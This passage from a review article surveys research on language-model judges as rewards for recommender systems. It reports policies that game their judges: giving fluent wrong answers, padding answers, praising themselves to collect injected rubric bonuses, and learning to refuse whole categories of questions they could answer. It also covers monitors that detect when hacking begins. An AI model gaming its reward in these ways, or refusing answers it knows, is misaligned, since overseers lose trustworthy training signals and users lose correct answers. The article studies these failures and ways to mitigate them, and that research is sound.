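These results seem to conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues, where the more accurate judge did worse. The difference is probably due to the kinds of output that the policies moved towards. In Wang's experiment, they moved towards fluent wrong answers, which the initial test of the judge already contained. In Lyu's, they moved towards patterns that the accuracy test almost entirely lacked, so the test was a poor measure of the judge's accuracy on them.

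### Doubts that spread to a whole category

A judge can also do harm by rejecting good outputs. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

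With lenient judges, the models learned to answer nearly every question, including ones they got wrong. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted an answer only if it judged the answer more than about 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only a 96% chance.

The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training, but it still answered questions about present-day countries. Its true reward on new questions from the same dataset fell from 80.7 to 69.0, on a scale where "I don't know" earns 50 and a correct answer earns 100.

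To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and kept the other verdicts fixed.

| Correct answers rejected, of 12 | Unseen former capitals refused |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 12 | 97% |

With a more lenient grader, changing all 12 verdicts from accept to reject raised refusals from 5% to 90%. The models could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model trained with the strict judge correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

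Llama also became stricter than its judge. Across four strict judges, it refused between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The judges had only partial doubts about former capitals, but the model learned to refuse them generally.

On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the model had mostly memorised which wrong answer to give to each training question. However, training with a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. A model can exploit a judge's error on new questions if it can recognise where the error applies from the type of question or the form of its own answer.

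A recommender can usually detect an item's genre, language or maker, so a judge that scores Korean-language films slightly too low, for example, could train it to stop recommending them. Average measures might not reveal this. In the trivia experiments, models trained with strict judges refused to give a known answer to 25.5 of every 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections, but training with the judges concentrated the refusals in certain categories. To notice a similar pattern, a recommender team would have to count how often items from each category are shown.

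When a judge wrongly accepts an item, the error may spread further in recommendation than in trivia. Each trivia question has its own answer, but a shop offers the same product to thousands of people, so a judge that overrates the product can repeat the error for all of them.

### Rewards based on written criteria

Many teams give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, so that it can score open-ended work. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the quality-plus-bias model, built an environment called CHERRL to study reward hacking with rubrics. Since nobody can observe the true quality of such work directly, they added a known bias to a judge's score:

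training score = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the output has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. For each feature, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the training score kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

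The step at which this began varied widely. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
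| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that were correlated with good answers tended to increase sharply earlier in training. Rewarding good answers also makes these features more common, so the policy has more chances to receive the bonus for them. This fits the results on loophole exposure, although there were only six runs.

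After hacking began, most features spread quickly, becoming at least 40 percentage points more common in 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On a test of following instructions, a model trained to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for one trained without the added bias and 31.7 for the untrained model. On the health test, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, slightly above the 8.5 of the model trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge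 may reward some of the same features.

The injected biases are simpler than natural ones, and the "clean" rubric score also comes from a language model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a bias spreads than about how often real rubrics fail.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model agent could use training logs to find when hacking began, without access to the clean score. Their best version found it in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors missed it in three runs. They examined each step separately, and a change of style is easier to see when early and late outputs are side by side.

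### Blocking known patterns

Blocking a known pattern did not prevent exploitation in any of four runs by Lyu and colleagues, who added a rule rejecting one pattern in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but that was not the one the policy had exploited, and it exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, and exploitation started 10 and 20 steps later with a different one.

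### KL penalties

A KL penalty worked well in the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, but the evidence with language model judges is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first. The paper tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and according to a stronger judge, all led to reward hacking similar to that without a penalty. Yue and Vance used a weight of 0.2 in their main runs, and whole categories still disappeared. The penalty did prevent other damage in their experiments, where accuracy fell by half without it in two runs with a lenient judge.

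Even a fairly strong penalty may not keep a pattern the judge favours rare. Suppose the judge accepts the earlier pattern, which starts at 2% of outputs, 60% of the time and other outputs 21% of the time. If we treat those rates as fixed rewards, the exp(reward/β) rule from Gans's example gives the best policy under the penalty. With β at 0.04, the pattern ends up at over 99% of outputs. With β at 0.1 it makes up half, and at 0.2 about one in eight, which is still six times its starting share.

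The penalty also limits good changes, because it measures only distance from the starting policy. A truly better type of answer with the same starting frequency and acceptance rate would become more common by exactly the same amount.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different limit on training. Their method maximises

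average R − γ · ‖∇R‖²

The gradient, ∇R, is how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method steers training away from sharp peaks, where a tiny change in the policy changes the reward a lot, and towards flatter regions.

The argument is that sharp peaks in a judge's scores are often errors, because two answers that mean nearly the same thing should be similar in quality. If the judge scores one much higher, perhaps because of a few extra brackets, at least one of the scores must be wrong.

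They tested this on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems the trained policy solved.

| Method | 0.5B policy, judge's reward | 1.5B policy, judge's reward | 0.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
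| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

With the judge's reward, the KL penalty substantially improved the larger policy's accuracy but did little for the smaller one's. It lowered the smaller policy's accuracy when the reward was an exact check. Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every column, but even with it, both policies solved fewer problems with the judge's reward than they did with the exact check and no regularisation.

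The method relies on errors being sharp, and some are not. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong, and could even cause reward hacking there, though they did not observe this. A judge's doubt about former capitals might create such a region, because it lowers scores similarly across a whole category. A general preference for long answers might create another. The paper's theory also assumes continuous actions with a meaningful distance between them, which a catalogue of separate products does not automatically provide.

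### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel many of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much this can help. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of the average error adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances and divides by J²:

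Var(average error) = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With five judges and no correlation, the variance falls to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.6σ², and no number of extra judges can bring it below 0.5σ². The panel is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which is 1.7 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5. In an audit of real models, Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four were worth about 1.5.

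Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If all five add a point for long answers, they agree perfectly and the average is a point too high. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were a point better, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. A system that generates K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score tends to pick one that the panel overrates. The paper's upper limit on this expected overrating grows with √(log K), so the limit more than doubles when K rises from 2 to 32.

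Panels still helped in an experiment by Afrin and Shihab, in which five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The panel overrated its choices less than single judges did, and it picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often, averaged over tests with different numbers of candidate answers. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly chose better answers than a plain average did. However, the model that generated the answers was right only 3% of the time, and the experiment did not train a policy.

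A panel of judges fails when its members share an error, as happened with the former capitals. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, yet at the strict setting it rejected 11 of the 12 former capitals for one model and 10 for the other. After training, the models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions in this category. In a comparison of four of these judges, each from a different developer, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too.

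Yue and Vance had more success without a judge. They sampled each question 32 times before training and rewarded the model's most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This worked almost as well as training on the correct answers, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the former capitals. The method is less promising for recommenders, because agreement among a recommender's samples shows which items it already favours, and those may just be bestsellers.

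To measure the error that a panel shares, a team needs an estimate of quality from outside the panel. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in this outside estimate look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel, which is a problem with using a stronger language model as the source. They also compared two language model judges from different families as outside estimates. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are closer to the task of judging a recommendation.

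## Can a language model judge what a particular person would want?

A language model needs information about the user to judge what that user would want. Given only the item, it can at best estimate the item's mean score across users, which leaves out individual preferences. Training a recommender on such estimates could narrow its recommendations, as training on item means alone did in experiments by Li and colleagues.

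*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much personalization matters for chatbot replies. Its baseline always uses the language model that people like best on average. Choosing the model that the average user would prefer for each prompt beats that baseline 54% of the time. Also accounting for the individual user's tastes raises the win rate to 65%. Both win rates come from a statistical model of users' preferences, not from new votes by users.

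A developer can give the judge a person's history, but a history often supports more than one verdict.

### Two convincing arguments about one row

*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Netflix, whose homepage shows rows of recommended titles. The judge receives a member's viewing history, the current session's context (such as the time and device) and one row. It predicts whether the member will play something from the row or skip it.

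The researchers asked a capable language model, which they had not trained on members' behaviour, to argue both that a member would play a row and that the same member would skip it. It argued that the member would play the row because their recent viewing was light-hearted and the row had romantic and comic titles. It also argued that they would skip it because their longer history showed a taste for more intense drama. The member actually skipped the row.

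The model had not simply made things up. The researchers discarded every pair in which either argument misdescribed a title, invented something in the history or gave the member a trait without evidence. Of 1,246 pairs, 960 survived. In 916 of those, the arguments differed over at least one of four questions:

- Does recent viewing matter more than long-term habits?
- Should a row suit all of a person's tastes or just one of them?
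- Does this person prefer popular titles or niche ones?
- Do they want something new or something familiar?

The test shows that a factually accurate and persuasive reason is weak evidence that a verdict is right, so a team can't validate a personalised judge just by reading its explanations. The test doesn't show that the model would give either verdict if asked an open question, because the researchers told it which outcome to defend.

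The researchers also asked for open verdicts from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, on data with equal numbers of plays and skips. With the simplest prompt, it predicted "play" three times as often as "skip". Asking whether the member would skip the row, instead of whether they would play something, raised the ratio to 20. A prompt about viewing habits raised it to 34. A judge that approves nearly everything would provide little training signal for GRPO.

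The best of the ten prompts asked for a brief analysis before the verdict, but it scored only 4% higher than the simplest one.

### Training the judge on what people played

Each pair of arguments contained one that matched what the member did. The researchers used these pairs to train Llama in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the matching argument and its verdict. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, it learned from the contrast between the two arguments. DPO increases

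log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy. The chosen response here is the argument that matched the member's behaviour. The model therefore learns to favour it over an equally fluent argument from the same history.

For comparison, the researchers also trained versions on the verdicts alone, "play" or "skip". The table shows the change in macro-F1 relative to the untrained model with the simplest prompt. For each verdict, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "play" and "skip".

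| Training | Verdict only | Reasons, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +4.21% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +12.23% | +11.35% |
| DPO | +28.37% | +23.56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | +30.58% | +32.19% |

The best version predicted "play" 1.05 times as often as "skip", so the bias had almost disappeared. Its macro-F1 was within 0.1% of that of the model Netflix already used for offline evaluation, a neural network with a large set of hand-built features. The language model needed only a text record of up to 50 past events, the session context and the row, so it would save engineering work, but it was no more accurate. The paper reports only relative gains, so readers can't tell how often either system is wrong.

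Training on verdicts alone gave a gain of 30.58%, compared with 32.19% when the model also learned the written reasons, so most of the improvement came from learning what members play.

Ziabari and colleagues say that the judge's reasons show which parts of a person's history drive each prediction, but they did not test this. A larger model wrote the reasons used in training after being told which outcome to justify, so the judge may have learned to write plausible reasons for predictions it makes in some other way.

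### What a play leaves out

Training on plays gives the judge a way to choose between two plausible arguments, but it also builds the flaws of plays as a standard into the judge. Some of these flaws come from how the researchers labelled the data. When a member played a title, the researchers counted its row as a play and every row above it as a skip, assuming the member had seen them all.

Someone who opens Netflix to find one particular film may scroll past several rows they would have enjoyed on another evening, and the rule labels each one a bad recommendation. The rule also produces no labels unless the person plays something, so it misses sessions where someone browses for twenty minutes, finds nothing and closes the app, even though the recommender has clearly failed.

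The label also records only that the member played the film, so one they loved counts the same as one they abandoned after five minutes. If misleading artwork leads many people to play films they regret starting, an accurate judge will predict those plays and write a sensible-looking reason for each. In effect, the judge computes P(play), a feature like those in a weighted-sum reward, and has the same flaw, because playing a film doesn't mean being glad to have watched it.

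People can tell a recommender some of what their plays don't show. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a recommender that optimises for users' written requests as well as their engagement, so someone who tends to click on true-crime series could still ask for fewer of them. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

### How much text reveals about taste

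Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) found in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* that a language model reading reviews and descriptions rivals collaborative filtering trained on about a million interactions. This is evidence against one possible reading of the Netflix results, that a language model can predict little about what a person wants until it is trained on behaviour.

Some researchers argue that people form preferences over the features of items rather than the items themselves. A five-star rating for a novel doesn't reveal whether the reader liked the plot, the setting or the prose, but a review often does. An item's description is also available before anyone has bought the item, when collaborative filtering has nothing to learn from. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that language models were competitive with collaborative filtering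 for users with little or no history.

Interaction data was still useful alongside the language model. Cruz and colleagues compared three ways of representing preferences, and simple combinations of all three consistently did best. Text and interactions therefore seem to contain different information about a person.

Whether text helps may also depend on the viewer. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Agah, 2026) compared profiles written by a language model with profiles that aggregate a person's viewing history numerically. The written profiles worked better for people whose next choices differed from their past ones, while the numerical profiles worked better for habitual viewers, about four-fifths of users. The written profiles also drew recommendations towards popular titles, so the service showed substantially less of its catalogue. Rewards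 based on collaborative filtering caused a similar narrowing in training, but here the profiles caused it.

Predicting existing preferences well is not enough to make a model a safe reward, because a test on past preferences doesn't measure loophole exposure.

### A judge that already knows the answer

*RecLAIF* (He, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) used a language model judge to train a recommender. The recommender, Mistral 7B, reads a person's history and a short list of candidates, describes the person's tastes and ranks its suggestions, giving reasons. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, compares two responses on relevance, diversity and the quality of the explanation, then picks one. The recommender trains on these choices with DPO, and the cycle repeats.

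On data from the music service Last.fm, the trained recommender's first choice was the artist the person listened to next in 51% of cases. Claude, without training for the task, was right in 41%. On a small set of beauty products, with 253 users, the figures were 39% for the recommender and 28% for Claude.

When Claude judged the recommender's suggestions, its prompt included the item the person actually chose next, with instructions to score relevance by how closely the suggestions matched it. Claude did not have this information when it made recommendations itself, which helps explain how the recommender could overtake it. The gain in relevance doesn't show that Claude can tell what a person wants, because the relevance scores relied on the person's logged choice.

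Claude had to use its own judgement on explanations, but He and colleagues also used Claude to score the explanations afterwards, which makes the evaluation circular. Even so, the scores hardly changed. The trained recommender scored 86.1 out of 100 on the beauty data, compared with 88.0 for the original Mistral, and 88.8 on Last.fm, compared with 87.9. No people rated the explanations, so the checks against human behaviour covered only relevance, using logged choices and, in a separate test on Amazon searches, existing relevance labels.

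### Feedback that can't award points

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, gave a language model a more limited role. Their method, VerRec, uses it to simulate a user who comments on suggestions during training:

1. The recommender proposes an item.
2. The simulated user reads a summary of the real person's past ratings and reviews, along with other people's reviews of the item, and writes a likely rating and review.
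3. The recommender reads this feedback and proposes an item again.
4. GRPO trains on both proposals, using a hit-or-miss reward with a ranking penalty, as in MiniOneRec.

In one example, the history contains *The Hobbit*, a Narnia book and two Harry Potter books. The recommender proposes *Twilight*, and the simulated user gives it two stars, asking for "less romance and more adventure". The recommender then proposes *The Lightning Thief*.

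The simulated user affects which items the recommender tries, but not which ones earn a reward, because that depends on logged choices. If the simulated user praises a bad item, the recommender may waste an attempt on something similar, but a policy can't raise its reward merely by getting praise. The policy can still exploit any flaws in logged choices as a standard.

Starting from the same model, VerRec's training produced a higher HR@10 than MiniOneRec's on all three datasets: 0.0525 versus 0.0477 on phone accessories, 0.0279 versus 0.0247 on baby products, and 0.0623 versus 0.0587 on books. The simulator is not needed after training.

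In one control, the recommender received feedback written for a randomly chosen other user about the same item, and it performed worse than with no feedback. When the feedback was only "I like it" or "I do not like it", based on the logs, the recommender performed about as well as with no feedback. The benefit therefore seems to come from specific comments that fit the person.

Chen and colleagues also compared the simulated ratings and reviews with real people's. The simulated ratings were off by an average of 0.83 stars for phone accessories, 0.80 for baby products and 0.58 for books. These errors were smaller than those of two other language model simulators. But the prompt includes the person's and the item's average ratings, and the comparison doesn't include a simple formula based on those averages, so the errors alone don't show how well the simulator captured anyone's taste. No live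 users tested the recommendations.

### Simulated users that imitate real sessions

A simulated user can also help evaluate a recommender by browsing its suggestions. Developers often tell a language model to act like a typical customer, but the resulting behaviour may mostly reflect the model's own defaults. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded human sessions.

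The model first learned to predict which page follows an action, such as clicking on a product. Then, at each step of a human session, it generated three other actions that it considered plausible. Given the result of each, it wrote an explanation of why the human's action was better, and it trained on the explanation and the action together. As in the Netflix study, the model that wrote the explanations had been given the right answer, so the explanations may not describe why the person acted as they did.

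On recorded sessions from real shoppers, 51% of AlignUSER's predictions of the next action were exactly right, including the button clicked or the search text entered. The best earlier simulator was right 24% of the time. AlignUSER's simulated shoppers visited 5.1 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for real shoppers, and their purchase rate differed from the real rate by 2.5 percentage points.

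An enhanced version, AlignUSER+, was also tested on reproducing the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. Its estimates of how many pages people visited under each recommendation strategy had a higher rank correlation with the real figures than those of any other simulator tested. This is a stronger check than predicting single clicks, because a team would use the simulator to compare strategies. But the number of pages visited is itself a proxy, since people may visit more pages because they are enjoying themselves or because they can't find what they want to eat.

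The evidence that the simulated users share an individual's tastes is weaker. Each simulated user saw 20 films and had to pick out the ones its human counterpart had already interacted with. AlignUSER identified 80% of these films when they made up half the list, but only 43% when they made up a tenth of it. In a real catalogue, the share of films that any one person has watched is much smaller still.

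The paper also reports a "human-likeness" score of more than 4 out of 5, but the score came from GPT-4o, another language model. Bougie and colleagues warn that simulated users can reproduce biases from the underlying model and may behave poorly in situations that are rare in the human data. A new recommender may create such situations. The researchers recommend using simulated users alongside feedback from real people, not in place of it.

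### Leaving the personal part out

Netflix has also used language model judges for questions that depend less on the individual, such as how good a show's synopsis is. sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that professional writers practised for eight rounds to agree on the criteria, then scored about 600 synopses to create a reference set. The judge agreed with expert writers at least 85% of the time, according to daily.dev's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM as a Judge*. Higher scores were also associated with more people starting a show and fewer abandoning it soon afterwards.

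Another system checks explanations of recommendations, such as a sentence telling a member that a film is a heartfelt holiday romance like one they have watched. Netflix described it in a Technology Blog post, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge: Building, Aligning, and Monitoring at scale* (14 October 2026), based on the research paper *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

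The system judges each explanation once for the item, not for each member. A separate personalisation model then chooses which approved explanation to show each member. The judge therefore only has to decide whether an explanation is, for example, accurate, specific to the title and inoffensive. Human raters can check those judgements without knowing the member.

Netflix's writing experts defined three conditions that every explanation must meet, though the company has not published their wording. Each condition has its own language model judge, which returns a pass or fail and a reason. The team tested the judges on about 900 explanations that people had labelled, with a written reason for every fail. To improve a judge, another language model rewrites its rubric based on the judge's wrong verdicts and its correct rejections made for the wrong reason. The team gives three times as much weight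 to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones.

If an explanation fails any condition, the judge sends its reason to the model that wrote the explanation, which tries again, so a wrong reason is a problem even when the rejection is correct. After three failed retries, the system drops the explanation, since showing none does less harm than showing a misleading one. During a five-week test, the system evaluated hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and more than 75% passed.

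Retries also give bad explanations more chances to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad explanations, and a weak writing model produces four bad drafts in a row. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. The judge's feedback should make later drafts better than this example assumes, but it also reveals what the judge accepts. Netflix found little benefit beyond three or four retries with its stronger writing models. With the weakest, fewer than half of the explanations passed even after 12 retries.

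**The weekly check.** Each week, people re-score about 300 explanations. The sample includes some that passed immediately, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rate each one, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The team then scores the judge and each rater against that verdict, and requires

judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

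The judge must catch at least 80% of the bad explanations if three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of them, but only 50% if the raters catch 95%, 80% and 65%. Lowering the threshold this way avoids blaming the judge in a week when the cases are hard for people too. But it also means that a judge that is getting much worse could pass in a week when the raters disagree, and three raters give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree in general.

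**Approval of changes.** If a judge falls below the limit, the system starts to revise its rubric. A person must approve the new version before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one so it can switch back. The judges stayed within the limit every week of the test, so this procedure has never run on the live service.

The weekly reviews were still useful because people noticed faults that did not show up in the agreement scores. For example, some explanations compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, adds that some explanations met a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". A writing model trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to use such adjectives everywhere. When a fault recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines for the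 human raters and the judges, or adds a separate rule, such as one against using certain kinds of title for comparisons.

The five-week test covered tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and 0.3% more of their sessions led to a play. Both differences were statistically significant. But Kong and colleagues did not include a group that saw explanations without the judges' checks, so the test measures the effect of the whole feature, not how much the judges added. They suggest using the judges' verdicts to train the writing model in future, which would optimise against the judges much more strongly than three retries do.

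## What should the reward be compared with?

Vendrov and Nixon argued in an essay that large recommenders optimise easy measures, such as clicks and time spent, that are only weakly related to what users care about. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, an engineer working on Netflix's recommender questioned whether it means anything to call a recommender misaligned with its users. The engineer was sure that people preferred Netflix's suggestions to a random selection, so in that basic sense the system was already aligned. Without a better measure, the engineer could not tell whether a change was an improvement.

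A reward can be wrong only relative to some standard. That standard only has to rank policies, because misspecification concerns which of two policies is better, so no absolute measure of alignment is needed. Beating random selection is a very weak test, because a reward could pass it and still favour the worse of two reasonable policies every time.

### Four candidate standards

The reward is usually compared with people's observed choices. These are plentiful, and they take up people's time, whereas answering a survey takes very little effort. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, because people may say one thing and do another, or may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. But people often choose without thinking.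 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

In-the-moment surveys ask about a single item, such as "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues argue for giving the answers more weight than platforms do now. They cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking and that this can improve retention. But the Netflix engineer said that only a small fraction of users rate anything, and those who do may differ from the rest. People may also describe what they wish they watched, asking for uplifting documentaries and then watching crime shows.

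The engineer preferred retention, the share of people who keep using or paying for a service. People think harder about paying for another month than about clicking on a film, and a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to offer something worth paying for. This argument is weaker for a free service. People also stay out of habit or because their friends are there, and they leave for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. Retention takes months to observe, so companies look for short-term metrics that predict it.

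Vendrov and Nixon defend judgement after reflection, meaning what people would want with more information and time to deliberate. They suggest, for example, sending users a monthly summary of how they divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, and letting them set the division they prefer. This standard accounts for regret directly, but nobody can observe what a person would want under ideal conditions. Real reflection can also go wrong, as when someone removes all light entertainment on a Sunday morning and then finds nothing they want to watch on Tuesday night. And because considered judgements are expensive to collect, a company would probably train a model to predict them, which a policy could then exploit like any other judge.

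The standards can conflict. The engineer asked what to conclude if following people's stated preferences made more of them cancel their subscriptions. They may have valued the old recommendations more than they admitted, or they may now watch only what they want and no longer need one. The cancellations alone can't show which explanation is right.

### When more viewing means less welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues show how choices can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and welfare means the welfare of the reflective self. Four quantities describe a session:

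- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of what the person would otherwise do with the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one. The paper calls this "moreishness".

The person keeps watching while either self wants to. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W each. The expected session length and welfare are

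length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the person wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as a platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

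| Moreishness, p | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the person stays away) |

Each step down to the fourth row looks like progress in the logs, but after that the person quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this simple case the value of p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. Here that happens at 10 items, when p is about 0.83.

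A real improvement can produce the same session length as this decline. If the platform keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.875 by offering content that stays interesting for longer, people also watch eight items on average, but their welfare is 8 instead of 2. Retention is little better as a standard in this example, because it reflects the person's departure but not the fall in welfare from 5 to 1 beforehand.

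Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping content may also be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls after that, so engagement is a good guide to welfare up to p = 0.5 but a bad one beyond it.

The two measures can also diverge when nobody acts on impulse. If a repair site replaces a few short videos with a long, padded series, v might fall to 1.4 and q rise to 0.9. With p at 0, people then watch 10 items instead of five because they take longer to find what they came for, and their welfare falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, either it is more moreish or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

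Engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If p is never above a and v is always within b of some typical value v₀, maximising engagement costs the user at most

2b × (session length at the best content) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

If a and b are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and a session has five items, the loss is at most about 0.6, compared with a welfare of around 5. A language-learning app with short lessons of similar quality might meet these conditions, but a video feed that mixes lectures with celebrity gossip probably would not.

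A company can use surveys to find out which situation it is in by comparing versions of the recommender and checking whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. This is more informative than checking whether people rate their longer sessions more highly. In the third row of the table, sessions of one item have an average welfare of 1, sessions of 10 items about 2, and sessions of 30 items about 10, because longer sessions tend to be the ones in which the person wanted a lot. Yet removing the moreishness would raise average welfare from 2 to 5. The company could also ask people how much they had wanted to watch. If they wanted five items and watched eight, the excess of three implies that p is 0.75.

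Eliminating unwanted viewing would be a poor goal, however. In the example where gripping content is also better, welfare is highest when people watch one more item than they meant to. A person who never opens the app also has no unwanted viewing.

The model assumes that people can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and that their tastes stay fixed. It also gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective view as a premise, so someone who thinks an hour of mindless fun is worth something in itself could accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion.

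### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how far what people choose differs from what they say they want on a real feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). They used a browser extension to collect the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow, so the difference between the sets comes from the ranking.

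The table shows the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation of each measure in the chronological feed, so an effect of 0.24 is about a quarter of that measure's typical spread.

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
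| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
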